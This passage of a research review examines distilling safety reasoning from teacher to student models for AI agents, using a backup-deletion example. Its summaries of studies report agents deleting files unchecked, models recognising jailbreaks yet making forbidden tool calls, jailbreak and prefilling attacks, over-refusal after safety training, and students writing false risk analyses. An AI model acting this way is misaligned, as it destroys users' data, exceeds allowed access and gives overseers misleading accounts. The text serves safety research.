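Suppose the student has written its analysis of the backups and is about to write its decision. Given the same text, the teacher assigns 60 percent to "update", 35 percent to "refuse" and 5 percent to "proceed", while the student assigns them 20, 75 and 5 percent. The divergence at this token is 0.39, and training lowers it by moving the student's probability from "refuse" to "update". The SFT loss, by contrast, uses only the word the teacher chose. It also measures the student's probabilities after the teacher's text, so it may never correct the student at a point the student reaches in its own writing.

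The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies seldom share for frontier models. Lyu and colleagues add that the teacher and student typically have to come from the same model family. A developer using GPT-5.4 to teach a Qwen model therefore can't apply this loss directly. The student also has to generate new text throughout training, which takes time.

### Correcting a single step

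Lyu and colleagues' method, SCoRe, needs only the teacher's text. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first learns the basic loop of reasoning and tool use from a 72-billion-parameter teacher's full trajectories on 20 percent of the tasks. It then attempts new tasks alone. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and rewrites only that step, and the student continues from there. The teacher may intervene up to five times. If the student then gets the right answer, the corrected trajectory goes into the training data. Most tasks that needed help needed one correction.

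Half of these new tasks go to further SFT and half to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning starts just before the student's original error, and gives the student full reward for solving the task and a smaller reward for matching the teacher's correction.

These tests involve real agents with a Python interpreter and a search engine, but none of the tasks concern harm. On eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, a student that imitated full teacher trajectories averaged 43.0. With the same data budget, SFT on corrected trajectories raised the average to 46.1, and reinforcement learning raised it to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. The corrections alone account for about a third of the gain. On four harder web-search benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter student, imitation scored 22.8, on-policy distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher scored 24.2,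 and SFT on corrected trajectories scored 25.4.

SCoRe accepts a correction if the student goes on to solve the task. But a trajectory can solve the task and still contain a harmful step, such as deleting the backups to free disk space. A developer who wanted to use SCoRe for risk analyses would therefore need a separate test of what the agent destroyed along the way.

The corrected trajectories also rarely show an agent recovering from a mistake, because the teacher's step replaces the wrong one and the teacher is prompted not to write as if it were correcting a mistake. The student can learn to check the off-site storage where it used to delete the folder, but it doesn't learn what to do after it has taken a wrong step. The grid-world agent's training had the same gap.

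The teacher also knows the correct answer when it looks for the error, so the risk of answer-conditioned reasoning returns. In one published example, the question is which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award and gave that as its answer, but the reference answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. In its corrected thought, the teacher calls the band's induction its most significant award and proposes to verify it. Nothing in the search results, as summarised in the example, pointed to the Hall of Fame, so a student trained on this step learns to guess.

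### Safety reasoning without a stronger teacher

Another approach is to let the student write its own training text. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognise the harm. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. A frozen copy of the student then writes its reasoning and refusal. The copy answers harmless prompts without any added instruction. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, removes unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest without seeing the instruction.

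The classifier removed few responses. For harmful prompts, it rejected 4.8 percent of responses from the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.2 percent from the 8-billion-parameter model. The highest rate was 12.9 percent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. These rates indicate that the models can refuse when told to. They are weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning, because the instruction had already given the models the verdict and the classifier judged only whether the response was safe.

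The instruction was essential. When Lee and colleagues left it out, they sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time passes this test about 3 percent of the time, so the filter keeps mostly prompts the student already handles safely. Training Qwen3-8B on this data did not improve its safety.

The next table compares ThinkSafe with SafeChain and STAR-1, two training sets that larger teachers generated. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is the average failure rate on three tests of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, so lower is better. The second is average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks.

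| Student | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe was the safest of the three on six of the seven students tested, and STAR-1 was the safest on the last one shown here. But the training sets differ in more than who wrote them. STAR-1, for instance, has only 1,000 examples. A better-controlled test trained two students of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, on each other's self-written data. Reasoning suffered in both cases, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points. Unfamiliar text can evidently harm a student's reasoning even when the model that wrote it is no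 stronger than the student.

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Let $p$ be the student's original distribution over responses, $\alpha$ the share of its responses that pass the filter, and $p^+$ its distribution over those that pass. For any other source $r$ of passing responses,

$$D(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The first term comes from removing unsafe responses and is unavoidable. The second is zero only if the training text follows the student's own distribution. The refusal instruction shifts that distribution somewhat, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence does not guarantee good performance.

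All these tests used single chat prompts without tools, so the approach may transfer poorly to actions. Most small models can explain why a request for a bomb recipe is harmful, but working out that newer backups depend on an old full copy takes knowledge and foresight that the student may lack and that instructions can't supply. Dai and colleagues' distributed-risk experiments support this concern. The agent's own base model produced no usable target for about half of the tasks, although their filter was stricter than a safety classifier.

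The wording of the instruction could also be an obstacle. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B either to evaluate a prompt's potential risks and give a reasoned refusal, or simply to refuse. Training the model on its responses to the first instruction made it noticeably less safe than training it on its responses to the second. A risk analysis needs an instruction like the first.

### A copy of the student as teacher

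ThinkSafe uses text the student wrote before training, so the text becomes less typical of the student as training goes on. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the on-policy loss. Its method, OPSA, is meant to reduce the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is given extra context, which encourages refusal for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. The student writes a response without this context, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's.

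This only works if the context makes the copy safer than the student. Fu and colleagues therefore tried 30 candidate contexts and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They trained three students with each of three contexts, whose rates ranged from 9 to 78 percent. In every student, contexts with higher rates led to less harmful behaviour after training.

Across five students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reasoning scores fell by an average of 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. OPSA's combined score for safety and over-refusal was also 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe's. But three of the five students still reasoned worse after OPSA than before training, and the smallest lost 3.7 points. On one test of harmless requests, Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8 percent after OPSA and 7.6 percent after ThinkSafe.

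One of their tests resembles recovering from a bad start. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that it begins by complying. These attacks succeeded 14.3 percent of the time against R1-Distill-1.5B after ThinkSafe and 3.6 percent after OPSA. They never succeeded against two of the Qwen3 students. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five students when the attacker kept revising its prompts.

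It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from training on the student's own text. Lee and colleagues ran a similar on-policy method on Qwen3-0.6B. Compared with ThinkSafe, it produced almost the same safety and 1.7 points better reasoning, but took 37 hours instead of 3. They used a plain refusal instruction and trained small added matrices, while Fu and colleagues chose the context carefully and trained all the parameters. Neither group tested its method on agents.

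### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

All on-policy methods depend on the teacher giving good guidance after the student has gone wrong. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this in mathematics, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers cut off the student's solutions at eight points, from the start to near the end, and had the teacher finish each partial solution 16 times.

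When the student's solution was correct, the teacher finished it correctly at least 93 percent of the time at every cut. The researchers also tested 85 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. The teacher was right 82 percent of the time when it started from scratch, but 29 percent of the time when it continued from the last cut. From that cut, 35 percent of its attempts ended in exactly the student's wrong answer. Length alone can't explain the drop, since long correct beginnings did no harm. The researchers estimate that about a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher rarely reached the right answer.

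The teacher could still find errors in the same beginnings when asked to list them without seeing the correct answer. A judge model that had the answer confirmed 73 to 81 percent of the errors the teacher listed. This share was about the same whether the teacher nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded at finishing the solution, but it doesn't account for errors the teacher missed.

A likely explanation is that the model treats a solution differently when continuing it than when critiquing it. To continue the solution, the model predicts what would come next, and after a page of confident wrong reasoning, more wrong reasoning is probable. When asked for a critique, the model examines the reasoning on the page. On-policy distillation relies on the teacher's next-token probabilities, which come from continuing the text.

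The researchers' method, CriticOPD, uses the critique to produce better probabilities. The teacher lists the errors in a failed solution, this time with the correct answer available. The student keeps its text through the last error, reads the critique, and writes a new ending. The teacher scores that ending with the critique in view, while the student trains on it without the critique. When the teacher took over three-quarters of the way through an ending, it finished correctly 67 percent of the time with the new endings, compared with 14 percent with the originals.

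The critique raised the scoring advantage of short continuations that corrected an error over ones that repeated it, from 0.24 per token under ordinary on-policy scoring to 1.47. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.1 percent with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7 percent with the full method. Giving the student the correct answer but no critique lowered accuracy to 48.7 percent, while giving it the critique but no answer left it at 53.7 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the explanation of the error, which fits the earlier evidence against showing a model only the answer. The trained student became only modestly better at recovering from its own errors, by about four percentage points at the latest cuts.

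A similar decline appears in chat safety. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often a teacher instructed to refuse could safely finish an unsafe response that the student had started. The rate dropped sharply as the student's part grew longer. They therefore limited the student to 128 tokens at first, and allowed 1,024 once the teacher could safely finish at least 75 percent of responses. With this schedule, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 86.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 82.8 percent under a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens and 85.1 percent under one of 512.

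Liu and colleagues also found that much of the on-policy signal is unrelated to safety. About 8 percent of tokens accounted for 80 percent of the divergence, and most of those tokens were function words, changes of phrasing or places where both models preferred the same word. Training only on tokens from a list of words that relate to safety or mark turning points, such as "illegal" or "wait", raised the rate further, to 91.2 percent. Such a list could backfire for risk analyses, because it would probably omit the "no" in "the history shows no other copy".

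### An agent several steps into a harmful plan

If teachers follow mistaken plans as they follow mistaken proofs, on-policy distillation could make an agent worse. Suppose the student decides at step 2 that `backups_old` is redundant, confirms at step 5 that no program is using it, and writes a deletion script at step 8. If the teacher takes over at step 9, its most probable next action may be to run the script, because the earlier steps are based on the folder being redundant. The loss would then train the student to run it. The same teacher is more likely to point to step 2 if asked which steps make unsupported claims.

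Training on only the early part of each trajectory, as Liu and colleagues do with chat responses, would avoid some of this bad guidance, but the student would get no practice at step 9, where the damage happens. A critique fits better here. The student would keep all eight steps, read that nobody had checked for another copy, and write a next thought that abandons the script. Training on such endings with the critique removed might teach it to back out of a plan by itself. SCoRe would replace step 2, so the student would never see how to stop at step 9.

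Correcting an attempt is harder for agents than in mathematics, because a student can rewrite the end of a proof but can't undo a deletion. If the script has already run, the critique has to lead the student to stop, tell the user and protect whatever remains. Training also requires an environment that the developer can restore to a chosen step. StepGuard's software already does this, and its planted risks could replace the correct answers that CriticOPD uses to decide which attempts need a critique.

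These results also favour a separate checker over an agent that reviews itself. A checker is prompted to critique from the start, while an agent that writes a risk analysis partway through its own trajectory is continuing from reasoning that already supports the action. The mathematics experiments used a small teacher, and a frontier model may be harder to mislead. A developer can test this by cutting harmful trajectories off at several steps and asking the teacher to continue each one and, in a separate prompt, to criticise it.

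## Whether the student learns the judgment or the wording

All of these training methods can bring a small model's decisions closer to its teacher's, but better decisions alone don't show that the student has learned the judgment as well as the wording. A developer can check whether the individual claims in the student's analyses are true, whether the analysis changes when the facts of the case change, and whether the action follows from the analysis.

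A student can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a user asks the student to delete the folder `backups_old`, and the student has found a tested off-site copy. If it writes "the history shows no other copy, so hold the deletion", its analysis is consistent but makes a false claim. If it writes "deleting backups can cause permanent loss, so hold the deletion", nothing in the analysis is false, but it might have written the same thing whatever it had found. And if it had never looked off-site, it might correctly write that nobody had checked for a copy, then delete the folder anyway.

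The evidence on each question comes from different models and tasks, much of it from outside agent safety.

### Are the claims true?

The most detailed evidence on claims comes from medicine. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* compared Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept only explanations that ended in the correct option, the equivalent of a decision-match filter. On 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent with a single answer per question, and from 74.7 to 84.4 percent when the researchers took the most common of 64 sampled answers.

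They then split one explanation per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the step, and told it to ignore tone and confidence and look only for factual errors. The error rates in the table exclude steps the judge marked as uncertain.

| Writer of the explanations | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Uncertain steps | Error rate |
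|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Student taught by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| Student taught by Qwen3-14B | 4,749 | 3,312 | 809 | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 itself | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

Part of the increase in the share of wrong steps comes from shorter explanations. The student taught by DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 3.2 correct steps per question, down from 5.6. But the number of wrong steps also rose by about a third, from 2.4 to 3.2 per question.

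The student can't simply have copied these errors, since the teacher's own steps were the most accurate. It learned to write like an expert without the expert's knowledge. The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, harmed the student less but also helped it less, raising accuracy over 64 samples only to 78.8 percent.

A judge that is shown the correct answer might mark a step as wrong just because the step discusses another option. The researchers repeated the audit on 500 questions without showing the judge the answer, and the error rate still rose after training, from 28.8 to 46.2 percent. It also rose, from 26.1 to 47.7 percent, when they rewrote each version's steps in the style of the other. A clinical expert then reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source. The estimated error rates were 27.4 percent before training, 40.7 percent after it, and 2.4 percent for the teacher.

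The size of the error rate depends heavily on the judge. GLM-4-32B, which gave no verdict on most steps, put it at 9.7 percent before training and 17.3 percent after, so the increase is much better established than the claim that half of the student's steps are false. For steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, the size of the increase also depends on what the judge is given. The error rate doubled from 31.1 to 61.8 percent when the judge was given the answer, but rose only from 33.2 to 43.3 percent when it wasn't, and that smaller rise could be chance.

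Filtering by the final answer would not remove the problem, because the error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training.

#### How answers can improve while reasoning gets worse

The 64 samples per question help explain this. Training turned 159 wrong majority answers into correct ones and 40 correct ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the untrained student's second most common answer. Of the 48 questions where none of the original 64 samples was correct, training corrected the majority answer on only 7. Most of the gain therefore came from shifting the student toward answers it already gave some of the time, which takes much less knowledge than getting every claim in an explanation right.

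The researchers cite an earlier result that fits this account. Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) found that students can still gain from training on explanations shuffled or cut down to a few key tokens, so coherent reasoning can't be the only thing that helps them.

Tri-Guard may have improved in a similar way, since training mainly moved its decisions from "refuse" to "update". The five fields of its analysis could have become less accurate at the same time, and readers could not tell from the published figures on attacks and completed tasks.

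The pattern seen with Qwen3-8B on medical questions was weaker or absent elsewhere. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.6 percent and the step error rate fell slightly, from 9.2 to 8.6 percent. On the medical questions, the weaker student Mistral-7B improved in accuracy from 48.6 to 67.6 percent, and its error rate fell from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. Errors rose less in larger students than in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B's error rate, for example, rose from 22.8 to 30.6 percent. The researchers conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can imitate an expert's style but lacks some of the knowledge behind it.

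A risk analysis fits the first part of that description, since one word such as "update" confirms very little of the text before it. But many of its claims are about the trajectory, which the student has in its input. The student can tell whether a log lists a second copy by reading the log, but it has to know from memory how a drug works. Claims about consequences are closer to the medical case. For example, the trajectory may not mention that newer backups depend on an old full copy. If distillation makes risk analyses less accurate, the errors will probably be concentrated in these claims.

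### Does the analysis respond to the facts?

A student can also pick up its teacher's habits without the skill behind them. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, using 40,000 explanations written by a larger model, Kimi K3. Accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 1.2 to 31.0 percent, and two more rounds of training on the student's own answers raised it to 42.8 percent.

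The researchers counted phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Before training, the student produced 11.9 of them per 1,000 tokens. The teacher's explanations contained 0.23 per 1,000, and after training on them the student's rate was nearly the same, at 0.27. The teacher had seen the correct product and had been told to be concise, and either could explain why it seldom reconsidered.

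Getting the student to use the phrases again did not make it reconsider usefully. When Aneesh and colleagues asked it to consider alternatives, the phrases became about 2.4 times as common, but accuracy did not measurably change. A checker might likewise write "let me verify whether another copy exists" without searching the history.

The researchers also told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The message contained no chemical evidence, so it gave the student no reason to change a correct answer. After training on the teacher's text alone, the student gave up 31 percent of its correct answers, compared with 5.7 percent after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only 6.3 percent of its wrong answers. A checker with this weakness could drop a sound warning about the backups because the agent called it mistaken.

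This is weaker evidence against distillation than it first appears. The untrained model got almost nothing right, so we can't tell whether training made it more or less fragile. The trained student's answers were also unstable without any pressure. When the researchers sampled a new answer, 41.8 percent of the reactions it had got right came out wrong. After the last round of training, that figure fell to 25.1 percent, but the student still lost 32.3 percent of its correct answers when told it was wrong. By then, false feedback did more harm than resampling. That last round trained the student to prefer its own correct answers to its incorrect ones, so the teacher's text is not an obvious cause of that harm.

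#### Judges that rely on surface cues

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to agents. It introduces a detector that classifies whole agent trajectories as safe or unsafe, and compares it with judges trained on the same labels through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its failure analysis includes two cases in which a fine-tuned judge classified an unsafe trajectory as safe.

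In one case, a user asks an agent to find his grandfather's blood pressure pills. The tool returns two bottles, with a note on each that its label is wrong. The bottle on the table is labelled as blood pressure medicine but contains diabetes pills. The agent sends the user to the table, and the judge classifies this as safe. In the other case, a user asks for two responses to a request to automate hate speech, one "aligned" and one "unaligned". The agent refuses in the aligned response but gives a working plan in the unaligned one, and the judge classifies this as safe too.

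Judges also misclassified safe trajectories as unsafe because they contained alarming words. In one case, a user asked an agent to analyse a file that turned out to contain malicious code. The agent only read the file and correctly identified the malicious code, but both the fine-tuned judge and the TRACE detector classified the trajectory as unsafe.

Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges rely on shallow matches and give too much weight to refusal phrases. This is plausible, and the judges also did much worse on some datasets they had not trained on. But a single wrong verdict doesn't show what caused it. A direct test would be to delete the refusal from the hate speech response and see whether the verdict changes. The published failures are also selected examples, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

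The judges had learned only from "safe" and "unsafe" labels and wrote no analysis, so their failures show how a model's learning can go wrong when training rewards only the verdict. Writing an analysis first might have helped with the pills if the judge had to quote the description of the bottle before deciding, but not if it simply wrote that the blood pressure pills were on the table.

### Does the action follow from the analysis?

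A model may take an action that it can identify as dangerous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose models on 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky in a simulated environment. In one example, similar to the backup case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

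The researchers tested the models on each case in three ways. They first described the situation and the action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. The models got at least 98.5 percent of these right. When the researchers showed the trajectory instead, the models recognised the risk in 60.4 to 88.4 percent of cases. Finally, the researchers placed the models in the trajectory just before the risky action and let them continue. The models behaved safely in only 4.9 to 25.6 percent of cases.

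The test design exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on the two questioning tests. The acting test started at points where agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed only if a judge gave it the highest safety score. The models were also not told to write a risk analysis before acting. They failed to use what they knew, which is different from writing a warning and then ignoring it.

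Simply adding safety guidelines to the prompt brought out much of this knowledge, raising GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9.1 to 53.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6 to 69.2 percent. When Tang and colleagues had the same model restate the case in general terms and then review each proposed action separately, the rates were 72.3 and 78.1 percent. This supports using a checker even when it is no more capable than the agent.

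The published examples also show that an inaccurate analysis can be followed by a good outcome. In one, GPT-4o-mini was about to turn on a pedestrian crossing light without checking the traffic. The reviewer, also GPT-4o-mini, wrote that an earlier step had failed because an intersection ID was missing, but the published trajectory contains no such failure. The reviewer also warned against changing the light without validation, and the agent then checked the traffic lights and did not turn on the crossing light.

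In another example, the agent had to email financial records to the user's accountant, but the file it consulted listed three accountants. The reviewer correctly objected to the date range and warned about privacy in general, but missed the main problem, which was that the recipient was unclear. The agent corrected the dates and sent the records to the first address. The crossing light review, by contrast, prevented harm even though it made a false claim.

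#### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for cases in which a model refuses in its text but makes a forbidden tool call. They gave six frontier models simulated tools in areas such as medicine, finance and software operations, then used jailbreak prompts to seek protected data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorised, they found 219 such cases, about 5 percent of the jailbreak attempts under that prompt. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 text refusals came with a forbidden call.

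In some of these cases, the model may not have ignored its own warning. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which the model wrote after its tool calls, so it may have fetched the data, seen what it was, and then declined to share it. Refusing after a deletion command has run is useless, but that is a problem of timing, which writing an analysis before each action is meant to solve.

The models' reasoning gives more direct evidence. In about 1,500 jailbreak attempts where nothing blocked its calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call 254 times. A keyword classifier found that in 222 of these, the model recognised the risk and went ahead. The researchers did not check the classifier against human ratings, so the number is approximate. It also covers only cases where the model made a forbidden call, and under neutral and safety-focused prompts this model made far fewer such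 calls than the other five.

In one example, Claude's reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak and committed to good security practice. It then requested four production credentials because the tools had their own access controls. That reasoning could be a particular problem for an agent with a checker, since the agent might propose a doubtful deletion expecting the checker to stop it, and the checker might allow it because the agent's plan seems careful.

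None of the models in these two studies was a small student trained on a teacher's risk analyses. The studies, along with the DeepSeek model in *SEAM* that noted a conflict and went ahead anyway, show that capable agents can recognise a risk and still act badly, but not whether distillation makes this more or less common.

When software enforces a checker's decisions, the remaining question is whether those decisions depend on the analysis before them. The medical audit tested something similar by cutting off explanations after each step and measuring which answer the student favoured. A student that chose its answer first and justified it afterwards would have strongly favoured that answer from the start. Training lowered the probability the student gave its eventual answer before any explanation from 0.75 to 0.64, and the student settled on an answer slightly later. Its text therefore seems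 to have influenced its answers at least as much as before training, although more of the text was false.

### The case for real transfer

Other evidence suggests that students learn more than phrases. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *EOPSA*, traced each sentence a student writes to its likely origin. They asked distilled models to solve new mathematics and science problems, then fed the solutions to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. For each model, they averaged the log-probabilities of each sentence's tokens, as Tri-Guard's confidence score does for a whole analysis, and converted the average back into a probability.

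A sentence counts as coming from the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does, and as coming from the student if the reverse is true. If the teacher and the original student give it similar probabilities but the distilled model's probability differs, usually because it is higher, the sentence counts as "boosted". If all three probabilities are similar, it counts as shared.

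Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the text on average, so the distilled models did not revert to their old way of writing on new problems. In LIMO-v2, one of the three models, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences early on than incorrect ones did. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing training examples rich in teacher sentences improved students across several pairs of models, which makes it more likely that these sentences help produce correct answers.

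In many of the early sentences, the teacher analysed the problem and planned the next steps. In the backup example, a student with the same habit would begin by listing what it must find out before approving a deletion. This habit is partly wording, but it can still lead the student to the right evidence, so judgment and wording are less distinct in such cases than the two accounts suggest.

The method could help find false sentences, though it can't confirm that a sentence is true. Suppose a student writes "the history shows no other copy" when the history lists one. A good teacher given the same history should give "no" a very low probability. If the sentence has ten tokens and the teacher gives nine of them a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.01, the sentence's score falls from 0.90 to 0.57. This drop is a much clearer signal than Tri-Guard's score gives, but measuring it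 requires the teacher's token probabilities.

Such a sentence would probably count as boosted under this scheme. If the teacher and the original student both give it a low probability, their probabilities are close together, and only the distilled student's is high. In the two smaller models Liu and colleagues tested, boosted sentences were more common in incorrect solutions. The researchers take this to mean that distillation activated unhelpful patterns the student already had, but some of the sentences may instead be new mistakes the student makes while imitating its teacher.

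The chemistry study also found evidence of real learning. When Aneesh and colleagues trained a stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same explanations, its accuracy rose from 26.3 to 79.0 percent. The teacher scored only 57.4 percent when it had to predict the products unaided. A student that merely reproduced the teacher's answers could not have beaten the teacher by so much.

Two other factors account for part of this result. Before training, the student finished fewer than half of its answers within the length limit but got 54 percent of the finished ones right, so shorter reasoning alone would have helped a good deal. The dataset also often leaves out the chemical that drives a reaction. In those cases the teacher tended to conclude that nothing would happen, while the student had learned from the recorded products to predict a product anyway.

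On reactions that form heterocycles, a type of ring structure, the 27-billion-parameter student scored 42.7 percent after training on the teacher's text, while the 8-billion-parameter student scored zero. The smaller student learned from the same explanations how to write about these reactions but not how to solve them. A developer therefore can't tell from reading a risk-analysis dataset whether it will teach a student to judge risk or only to write about it.

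### An experiment on the disk-cleaning case

For agents, the evidence supports two fairly limited conclusions. A distilled checker can make better decisions, as Tri-Guard does, and a capable agent can act against a risk it has recognised. Work in medicine and chemistry suggests that a student's claims may become less reliable as its decisions improve, or that it may stop searching for evidence because its teacher's text shows no search, but applying either finding to agents is an inference. The case for real transfer is also an inference from other fields, since the sentence tracing used mathematics and science problems.

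An experiment on the backup example could separate the two accounts. The user tells the agent to free disk space and permits it to delete any folder with a tested off-site copy. Early in the task, the agent reads in a storage log that the folder's restore test either passed or failed. Many steps later, it proposes to delete the folder. The folder has the same contents in every run, but it is called `backups_old` in half of the runs and `temp_files` in the other half. The correct decision depends only on the restore test.

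This gives four versions of the task that differ by a few words. Researchers could create 200 variations of the task, with different file sizes, lengths and phrasing, and run the student on all four versions of each. The invented results below show what each kind of student might do.

| Restore test | Folder name | Student with judgment holds the deletion | Student with wording holds the deletion |
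|---|---|---:|---:|
| Failed | `backups_old` | 96% | 96% |
| Failed | `temp_files` | 92% | 20% |
| Passed | `backups_old` | 10% | 90% |
| Passed | `temp_files` | 6% | 10% |

The two students are identical in the first row, which is the version most like a typical training example. To compare them across all four, let $h$ be the share of runs in which a student holds the deletion. The effect of the fact, $F$, and the effect of the cue, $C$, are

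$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{\text{failed, backups}} - h_{\text{passed, backups}}) + (h_{\text{failed, temp}} - h_{\text{passed, temp}})\big]$$

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{\text{failed, backups}} - h_{\text{failed, temp}}) + (h_{\text{passed, backups}} - h_{\text{passed, temp}})\big]$$

The student that learned the judgment has an $F$ of 86 points and a $C$ of 4, while the student that learned the wording has an $F$ of 8 and a $C$ of 78. Real students will probably fall in between, so the researchers should also test the same model before distillation. Distillation has taught the student to use the evidence if it raises $F$ and leaves $C$ unchanged, and to react to the folder's name if it mainly raises $C$. Running the teacher on the same tasks would show whether a model can find the log entry at all.

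The researchers can use the same runs to answer the other two questions. A reader, or simple software, can check whether each analysis reports the restore test correctly. To test whether the decision depends on the analysis, the researchers can replace "the restore test failed" with "the restore test passed" just before the student writes its decision. If the decision stays the same, the student may have used the result in the log instead, or it may not be using its analysis. Repeating the swap with the log removed from the student's input would rule out the first explanation.

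## Whether learned caution carries over to new tasks

A student that passes the restore-test experiment has shown judgment about cleaning a disk. Its developer may then connect it to a mail account or a customer database, where the irreversible steps are different. No developer can collect analyses for every task an agent will be given, so the value of distillation depends heavily on how the student handles tasks missing from its training data.

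### Copying a safe teacher on unfamiliar tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, in which Slutzky and colleagues compared two student models trained from the same teacher, GPT-5.2. The tasks involved customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of clients and sales. Each task was a template, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state, which the researchers filled with different values for each run.

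GPT-5.2 did every task both as a safe teacher and as an unsafe teacher. The safe teacher's prompt included seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning the user before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The unsafe teacher's prompt contained only the task. The researchers kept 30 tasks on which both teachers succeeded in all nine runs, giving 270 trajectories per teacher. They reserved six tasks for testing and trained each student on seven runs of the other 24, or 168 trajectories. They used the last two runs of those 24 tasks to test the student on familiar tasks with new values.

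The students were copies of a LLaMA-3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. They never saw the safety rules, so the safe teacher's student had to infer from examples when to give a warning. They were trained to produce only the teacher's raw actions, such as a click or the text to type into a field, and not the plan the teacher wrote before acting. The experiment therefore tests whether caution carries over when a student copies a careful teacher's actions without any written risk analysis.

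| Student of | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe teacher | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Unsafe teacher | 15.8% | 16.9% |

Both students copied their teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the unsafe teacher's student lost about one point, while the safe teacher's student lost more than nine. These figures are averages over eight repetitions, with standard deviations of two to four points.

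The error is the share of student actions that don't match the teacher's character for character. It counts harmless differences as errors, such as giving the right warning in different words or filling in two fields in a different order, so it doesn't measure harm. The students also predicted each action from the teacher's earlier actions, so the figures don't show how often they would break a rule when working alone. Slutzky and colleagues had software that checks a trajectory for violations of the seven rules, but they report only exact-match results for the students.

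The safe teacher's extra steps may explain its student's higher error on new tasks. The safe teacher took 2,673 steps in its 270 trajectories and the unsafe teacher took 2,349, so about 12 percent of the safe teacher's steps were extra, and most of these were presumably warnings. If a student got every extra step wrong on new tasks and otherwise did as well as the unsafe teacher's student, its error would be 0.88 × 16.9 + 0.12 × 100, or about 27 percent, which is close to the 25.9 percent observed. The result would fit equally well with a student that fills in new forms competently but leaves out nearly all the warnings, or with one that gives the warnings in slightly different words.

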